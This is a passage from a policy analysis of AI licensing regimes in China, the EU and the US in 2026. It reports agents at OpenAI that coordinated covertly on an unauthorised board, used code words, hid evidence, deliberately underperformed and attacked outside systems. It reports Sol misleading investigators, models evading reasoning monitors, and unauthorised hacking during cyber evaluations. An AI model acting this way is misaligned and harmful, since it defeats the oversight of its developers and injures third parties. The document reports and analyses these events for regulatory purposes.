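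These dates also weaken METR's reassurance about OpenAI's monitoring. METR published it on 26 June, when the agents had been misbehaving for several weeks without OpenAI understanding what was happening. But METR had correctly warned that an ordinary test before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to the company's systems.

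Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research later got some of that access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents divided up the work, used their own code words and hid evidence. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. A test that runs one copy of a model at a time can't reveal any of this. The investigators learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last of their six days at OpenAI, so a shorter visit would have missed it.

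Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the investigators' AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Much of that analysis came from Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI allowed them to study only the week of the attack. That excluded the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks was probably more important. A licensing authority should set the scope of any inquiry done for it. METR has asked for wider access in future investigations, including the ability to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four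 large developers by May 2026, so there would be many to investigate.

### Accidents during testing

When testers switch off a model's safeguards, a mistake in the setup can harm outsiders. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet.

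AISI had its own accident when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations (AISI). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and Sol took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

In AISI's case, the internet connection was deliberate. According to OpenAI, AISI wanted agents to download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's, but it didn't explicitly tell them how they could use the connection. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising because AISI had also disabled the filters against cyberattacks (Willison).

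A licensing law that exempted research and testing would therefore exempt some of the riskiest AI activity of 2026. The same rules should apply to outside auditors and government testers. An authority could require them to isolate the test environment and have someone watch each dangerous run live, with the power to stop it.

Isolation makes tests safer but less realistic. AISI's later study of Astra simulated everything, which avoided any risk to outsiders but gave the model more signs that its surroundings were fake. This trade-off has no obvious solution. A sensible approach would be to start with simulations and allow a live connection only for questions that can't be answered without one.

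### Can an imperfect test justify a refusal?

Even a test that misses many dangerous models can support a licensing decision if most of the models it flags are dangerous.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 60 per cent of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the other 900. It flags 60 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, and passes 922 models, 40 of which are dangerous. Being flagged therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 77 per cent, while passing lowers it only to about 4 per cent. A regulator could reasonably refuse the flagged models, but would need more evidence before approving the rest.

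False alarms are a bigger problem in tests of what a model tends to do than in tests of what it can do. If the authority refused a licence because of AISI's study of Astra, OpenAI could fairly reply that AISI had switched off the filters, chosen tempting scenarios and used a simulation that the model may have recognised. The authority could then ask for the same scenarios to be run with the filters on. If the filters stopped nearly every attack, it might license the model only with those filters and restricted internet access.

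An authority that instead demanded proof that a model had no dangerous capability would refuse every model, as it would under the Future of Life Institute's RT3. Approval has to rest on a wider safety case, including safeguards that would still work if the tests missed something. Souly and colleagues likewise conclude that closed test environments and monitoring are becoming more important as defences beyond the model's own behaviour.

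### Monitoring after release

Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 trials have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing a failure. A service with 10 million uses a day would have about 100 failures daily, and a monitor that caught one in five would find about 20 on the first day. Customers also put the model in situations that no tester thought of, and because these are real uses, the model can't correctly identify them as tests.

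Monitoring finds a problem only after the model has started to cause it, so it is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could be catastrophic. It can also miss the same kind of failure repeatedly, as OpenAI's monitors mostly did when Astra underperformed. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed them to do so.

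Developers also can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Monitoring a closed model therefore gives a regulator a few months to learn which of its abilities cause trouble before open models have similar ones.

During those months, an authority could grant a provisional licence for a limited group of customers and extend it only after reviewing the incidents. Conditions on response time would also matter, because the main message board in the Hugging Face incident attracted more than 50 agents within hours and about 1,200 within days. A developer's monitoring staff should be able to shut down a system immediately, without approval from the authority or from a manager who has a product to launch.

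## Approval before release in China, supervision in the European Union

China already requires companies to get the government's acceptance before launching a chatbot to the public. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 generative AI services had completed this process by 31 October 2026. The European Union lets developers release even the most powerful models without prior approval, but it can later investigate them, fine them and restrict their models.

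### Who has to file in China

The Chinese rules took effect in August 2023. They require an assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). That probably includes almost any open-ended chatbot. The requirement depends on whether the public uses the service, not on training compute, so it applies to a small model with a popular app but not to a huge model that only its developer's engineers use.

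According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, a company that builds or fine-tunes a model, or runs its own copy of someone else's, must complete a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company that only connects its product to a model already on file registers with its local cyberspace office instead. Companies had registered 955 applications this way by the end of October. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) add in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a generative product also needs a separate filing for its algorithm.

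The Chinese process is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record. Two scholars quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* disagree about how closely it resembles licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan writes that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by withholding official acceptance.

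Apple's experience supports Sheehan. Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае* reports that Apple began submitting parts of its iPhone AI service in early 2025, and that China paused the review that June. Apple completed the filing only on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The service relies partly on Alibaba's Qwen, which has had its own filing number since September 2023, so worries about the model's answers are unlikely to explain the whole delay. Apple is a foreign company and may not be typical. But whatever the process is called, a company needs officials' permission if they can keep its product off the market for a year by not finishing their review.

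### The pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a February 2024 technical document. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, universities and government bodies helped draft the standard.

| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
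|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether it answers questions it shouldn't refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |
| Whether the training data is clean | None | 4,000 items judged by people and 10 per cent of the data by software | At least 96 per cent clean by hand, 98 per cent by software |

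The standard's main text includes only the 90 per cent threshold. The others are in an appendix of reference methods, so officials may have some freedom to depart from them. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also question how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of these violate "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the rest concern business and personal rights, such as trade secrets and privacy, and the last two are inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

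The third test ensures that a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss anything political. The model must answer nearly all of the test's questions, which have to cover subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Developers must replenish all the question banks at least once a month.

### How a company would file a chatbot

Suppose a company in Hangzhou called Lanhe downloads an open model and fine-tunes it into a homework tutor. Lanhe runs its own copy, so it needs a full filing. Its staff first talk informally to the provincial cyberspace office. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, no rule requires this, but all companies do it. Lanhe also files its algorithm, which typically takes up to 40 working days (AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*).

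Meanwhile Lanhe prepares its safety assessment. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, writes the question banks and starts testing. Human reviewers accept 930 of 1,000 answers and the software accepts 950, so the tutor passes the first test. But it refuses only 279 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and the pass mark is 285.

Lanhe makes its filter stricter. The tutor now refuses 294 of those questions, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 ordinary ones, above the limit of 15, including one about the Long March. After more training, it refuses 288 of the first set and 12 of the ordinary questions, which passes both tests.

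Because children will use the tutor, Lanhe has to let parents limit their children's time on it. It also has to give users an easy way to opt out of having their conversations used for training. Lanhe then applies through the provincial office, and the CAC completes the filing and publishes the result in its register. Lanhe must show the model's name and filing number in the app or on its details page. A school-software company that later connects its product to the tutor needs only a local registration. After an important update to the model, Lanhe has to repeat its own safety assessment.

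The whole review takes two to four months according to Longterm Wiki, though that is a weak source. The register of approved services contained 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) and has quadrupled in the 22 months since. The CAC added 133 services in September and October 2026, or about three every working day. At that rate, officials probably can't study many of the models in depth.

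### A model could pass and still be dangerous

The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, hacking or a loss of human control. A few of the risks, such as "endangering national security", are broad enough to include some dangerous answers. But the tests measure whether a chatbot gives bad answers to a list of questions, not what it could do with tools and several days to work, so a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills could pass all of them.

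The pass marks are also much too loose for catastrophic risks. A chatbot can answer 5 per cent of forbidden questions and still pass the refusal test. If each attempt were independent, someone who asked it 20 times for help with a nerve agent would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer.

An average score can also hide a complete failure on one subject, much as Jensen Farms's 96 per cent did. The risk closest to helping someone make a poison is probably "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", and only 20 of the 2,000 questions have to cover it. A model could fail all 20 and still score 99 per cent. The refusal test wouldn't necessarily reveal the failure, because it doesn't have to cover that risk.

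These tests are reasonable for their main purpose, which is to estimate how often an ordinary user will see a forbidden or offensive answer. An average over 1,000 questions is a good measure of that, but it is the wrong measure when one answer could do most of the harm.

The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so it does not cover internal use. An evaluation like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face would not have required a filing. The standard requires developers to separate the computers that train a model from those that run it, but this is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, not to contain agents.

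Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself provide a service to the public either. Anyone who downloads the weights and launches a chatbot in China has to file, as Lanhe did, but someone who uses them privately does not. China's system therefore has much less control over who can have a model than over who can offer one to a Chinese audience.

### What the EU requires before release

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission defines general-purpose models as those that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*).

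The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before training ends. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model equally capable.

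Alder, the invented start-up whose medical model was trained with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have to notify the Commission. Alder might argue that a model trained mostly on medicine lacks the broad abilities that make the largest models dangerous. Under ControlAI's scheme, it would need a licence before training, but in the EU it could carry on while preparing its paperwork.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU's list covers most of the harms missing from China's.

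The Act describes these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and published in July 2025, turns them into specific steps. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter first writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, states which tiers the developer considers acceptable, and describes the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The developer then tests each model and writes a report, similar to a safety case, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

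Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. With so few auditors available, the second exception could become common. But under the Code, developers are to allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

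The developer sends its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. Customers may therefore be using a model before the office has seen the complete argument for its safety.

The Code's largest weakness as a substitute for licensing is that the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues wanted governments and the public to make that choice. The Commission can challenge the developer's choice, but the model is usually on sale by then.

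### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a model is a much stronger threat than a fine for a large company, which might risk 3 per cent of turnover, about eleven days' sales, to launch a valuable model a few months before its rivals.

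*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's power to evaluate models before release, but a developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to do so.

Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the rules on how developers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can see the case file and respond before it is fined. The law firm CMS reported that the draft would let the Commission require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it. That would be more access than METR's team gets at Anthropic, where the models' architecture is off limits.

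So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

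Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

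The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg they expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not fined either company or restricted any of their models.

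The proceedings could settle how far EU law governs a developer's internal work. The AI Act exempts some research before a product goes on sale, and the agents escaped during internal tests. But providers of systemic-risk models must also assess risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to do so. If the Commission wins that argument, it can punish careless internal use; otherwise, developers can run their most dangerous experiments before release with little risk of penalties under the Act.

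Uuk's newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. The criticism is fair, because the Commission is still setting up secure environments to test models itself and has to rely heavily on developers and the evaluators they hire until those are ready.

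The EU AI Act exempts open models from some of its documentation requirements, unless they pose systemic risk. If they do, their developers must do the same testing and reporting as developers of closed models that pose systemic risk. The power to recall a model is of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

### The same model in both places

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and wants to sell it as a chatbot in both China and the EU. The model is very good at breaking into computer networks. In the EU, sales can start on 1 March if the developer has done its tests and sent in its report. In China, sales start between May and July if the review takes two to four months, or much later if the CAC pauses it.

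The developer can predict its launch date far more easily in Europe than in China, but it can't predict how the Commission will later judge its safety report. China's pass marks are precise enough for the developer to run the tests beforehand and know roughly how it will score, but it can't predict when the officials will act or whether something other than the scores is delaying them. A company facing a European fine can read the file and reply to the accusations, while a Chinese applicant whose review has stopped has no decision to challenge.

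The Chinese tests would probably miss the model's most dangerous ability, hacking. The European report should cover it, because developers of systemic-risk models have to assess that risk. But if the developer tested badly or played down the results, the Commission might not find out until customers had been using the model for months.

The CAC can keep the chatbot off the market simply by not approving it. The Commission has to notice a problem, gather evidence and justify an order, and the model stays on the market in the meantime unless the Commission acts urgently. The draft of the August rules provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Those measures would matter more than the fine for a model that could do serious damage in its first week.

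## Government control of releases in the United States: the restrictions of 2026 and the bills to replace them

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, one of which had been on general sale for three days. The department used export controls, whose main purpose is to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Several bills in Congress would give the government explicit power to stop a release, but they differ widely in what officials would have to show and how a developer could object.

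### From Mythos to the June order

The change in American policy began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Their statements and actions changed markedly after April.

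By May the White House had drafted an order on vetting powerful models. Politico published a leaked copy on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing but abruptly postponed it.

The draft order would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed a nearly identical order with a limit of 30 days.

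The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes participation voluntary. Officials were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can give the government early access to a covered model and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it next. Trump also ruled out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models.

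The government's stated reasons mostly concerned cyberattacks. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working attacks and run complex operations with little human help. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Early access makes sense for the first two aims because, if a model can find a flaw in the software that runs a water plant, the plant's operator needs time to fix it before criminals can use the same model.

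The NSA has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, but it could still publish the score that makes a model "covered". Without that score, a developer can't predict which tier its model will be in. The tests also measure only hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

### Fable's three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but meant for general use, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic switched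 both models off for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

Export controls normally restrict sending goods or technology abroad, but American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. A letter about exports could therefore apply to foreign engineers in San Francisco. Lutnick's justification referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Congress used the same phrase in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so Anthropic would have found the letter harder to challenge than an ordinary regulation.

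Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter contained no details of the security concern. Officials had only described a possible jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

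Before the launch, the US government had also helped Anthropic's staff, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms test Fable's safeguards by trying to break them. Together they spent thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Cooperating with the government before release did not protect Anthropic afterwards.

Anthropic is not neutral, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right about this jailbreak. But the company's wider argument is persuasive. It suspects that no developer can make a model that resists every jailbreak. If so, a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a withdrawal would remove every frontier model from sale.

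A better rule would compare what an attacker can do using the jailbroken model with what they could already do without it. Suppose a public model finds 40 of 100 test vulnerabilities. Withdrawing a jailbroken model that finds 42 would achieve almost nothing, but the government would have a strong case for withdrawing one that finds 90.

The letter didn't explain the concern, so Anthropic had no defined condition to meet to get the models back. It called the directive a misunderstanding and began working to restore access. RUSI reports that Trump said after a G7 meeting that the company was no longer a national security threat, and that Anthropic and the White House were working on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is. Fable later returned, and 9to5Mac reported an upgraded version on 1 September. If Anthropic got the models back through negotiation, its case offers little guidance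 to the next company that gets such a letter.

### A request to OpenAI

The government apparently restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without any legal instrument. Later in June, OpenAI seemed to be limiting the model to a small set of American companies at the government's request, according to Dean Ball's essay *What Should Be Done* in Hyperdimensional. Ball worked in the White House in 2025 and contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. The essay carries a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views, so he presumably now has some connection with the company, which had an obvious interest in a wider release.

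OpenAI could not appeal against a request, because the decision was officially its own. It also could not safely ignore the request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

Ball had argued when Trump signed the June order that it really created an involuntary licensing regime, and he considered the two restrictions proof. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He expected the government to refuse every request to release a model as capable as Mythos until it had a standard that made it comfortable. This is plausible, since an official who approves a dangerous model will get the blame, while few people notice what is lost when a harmless one stays off the market.

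The US restrictions had a similar practical effect to licensing, although the word "licence" doesn't quite fit. OpenAI would have broken no known law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone, and Anthropic lost access to a product it had already launched. China's filing system also works much like licensing in practice, but China, unlike the United States, publishes its pass marks.

Ball considers the security concerns legitimate and says he warned about them while he was in the White House. He doesn't object to government action as such, but he doubts that the administration can write a good standard quickly. It hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and fired him within days. The centre's other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

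He also argues that developers need large-scale use to learn which safeguards work. This is a good argument when a filter blocks too many harmless questions, but a much weaker one when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

Delay also costs developers money. Ball says that they recover a significant share of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of it, and a 90-day review uses up half. A safety benefit can justify that loss, but a delay caused only by an official's indecision has no such benefit.

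RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials and that restricted access can be sensible. But it objects that a small group now decides who may use these models, by criteria that nobody outside the group can see. It contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can demand access to a model under powers set out in a published law.

According to the institute's commentary, customers in allied countries also learned that Washington could cut them off from a frontier model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own models or use Chinese ones they can download. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone. Anthropic was in an especially weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon and the government had designated it a supply-chain risk.

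### The due-process objection

Due process requires a government to follow a fair procedure before it takes something away from someone. The Fable directive lacked most of what such a procedure normally includes. Anthropic got no detailed reasons, could not have known the standard beforehand, and had no hearing before an independent decision-maker. By contrast, if the Food and Drug Administration suspends a food factory's registration, the factory gets a hearing within two working days.

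Some dangers are too urgent to wait for a hearing. If a jailbreak let criminals shut down hospitals, people could die during a two-day delay, and publishing the evidence would tell more criminals how to do it. Officials would be justified in acting first and keeping some evidence secret, but not in keeping the model off the market indefinitely without a hearing, since a judge can examine secret evidence in private. A law could, for example, let officials suspend a model for three days and require them to persuade a judge if they want longer.

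Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay two days before the directive that Trump's order should go further and require testing. He listed the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

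### The unpublished rulebook

At the White House on 4 August, officials presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered. The companies agreed to it, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the contents from people familiar with the talks and from other news reports.

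The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several parts of the administration review it and want a version nearly ready for launch rather than an early checkpoint.

The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments and log all access. Access by the developer's employees would also be limited. This limit comes close to requiring approval for internal use, which most American proposals do not do. But it applies only to developers that volunteer, and their engineers may have been using a model for months by the time it is ready for launch.

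Open models appear to be outside the framework, and their developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. This would also exclude the models that worry US officials most, the Chinese open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review could do little about those models even if it covered them, because their developers have no reason to submit them.

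Critics with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, said a rulebook that only the companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its decisions.

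### Bills that would let the government stop a release

The table compares four proposals for a formal power over releases.

| Proposal | Who decides | Standard | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Energy Department runs the tests | The developer must take part and hand over information; no pass mark | No deadline for testing | None specified |
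| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler, 2026) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The developer must generally carry out the NSA's recommendations | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | None reported |
| Senate duty-of-care draft (2026) | The government; its exact powers are unsettled | The model is unsafe; no published definition | Not settled | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators report within 72 hours; no deadline reported for the judge | Ordinary appeal from a court order |

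The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar a developer above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from deploying its system unless it took part in the Energy Department's testing programme, and would fine it at least $1 million for each day it broke that rule. Release would depend only on taking part, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for could presumably release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent rules, which could include the power to refuse a release.

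Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A substantial change to the model would require another review. Gottheimer thinks outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government.

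If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This prevents open-ended delays like the one Apple faced in China, but it also means that a model could go on sale because the NSA was too busy to finish reviewing it. If the agency had enough experts for only one full review at a time, and each review took 60 days, it could finish six a year. A seventh model would be released without a completed review, even if it was dangerous.

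Another bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, allows 45 days of access before release. Congress should find out how long a serious test takes before it chooses a period. GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to break into the British government's simulated network, so a month is enough for many such runs. But a month may be too short to build a new kind of test if the model has an ability that nobody expected.

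The Senate draft came from John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Reuters' account of the talks, relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests.

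A duty of care and a power to block releases complement each other. The duty always applies, even to dangers no official has thought of, but courts usually enforce it only after harm has occurred. The power to block can prevent the harm if officials recognise the danger in time.

### A judge between the government and the model

Anthropic's draft bill protects developers the most. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, relaying a Politico report, says the government could suspend a model only if the danger came from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report any such danger within 72 hours. The department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Other agencies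 would lose the power to halt a model's development, release or internal use on their own.

This would have made Lutnick's letter unlawful. It would also answer most of the due-process objection, since the developer would know the standard and an independent judge would apply it. Judges can issue a temporary order within hours of a request when necessary.

The standard itself is harder to defend. Suppose experts think a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people in the next year. The expected harm is 100 deaths, but a judge might reasonably conclude that a 1 per cent chance is not a near-term danger. The draft would then leave the model on the market, though few people would want to license it. The draft also omits automated AI research from its grounds for halting a model, a risk that Amodei said in June developers should have to test for.

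The time limits could also be too long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within days, so a similar attack could be over before the evaluators' report is due.

Companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Many auditors in Gujarat filed false reports when factories chose and paid them, so a ban on paying for good results probably solves only a small part of the problem.

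### How the bills would have handled Fable

The differences are easiest to see if each bill had been law in June.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have tested Fable if Anthropic had trained it with enough compute. Anthropic could have released the model as long as the company cooperated. The department might have included the jailbreak in its report, but that would not have had any automatic consequences.

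Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, Anthropic would have needed to give Fable to the NSA by 10 May to release it on 9 June, or by 10 April to allow for an extension. The NSA might have found the jailbreak and recommended a fix. But the review happens before release, so it offers no obvious way to deal with a jailbreak that someone discovers three days after release.

The Senate draft would presumably have let the government block Fable if it judged the model unsafe, and Anthropic could have sued. A detail that the negotiators had not made public would have determined whether Fable stayed on sale during the lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order directly.

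Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have had to connect the jailbreak to more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 casualties. If the jailbreak revealed only minor, well-known flaws, the government would very probably have lost.

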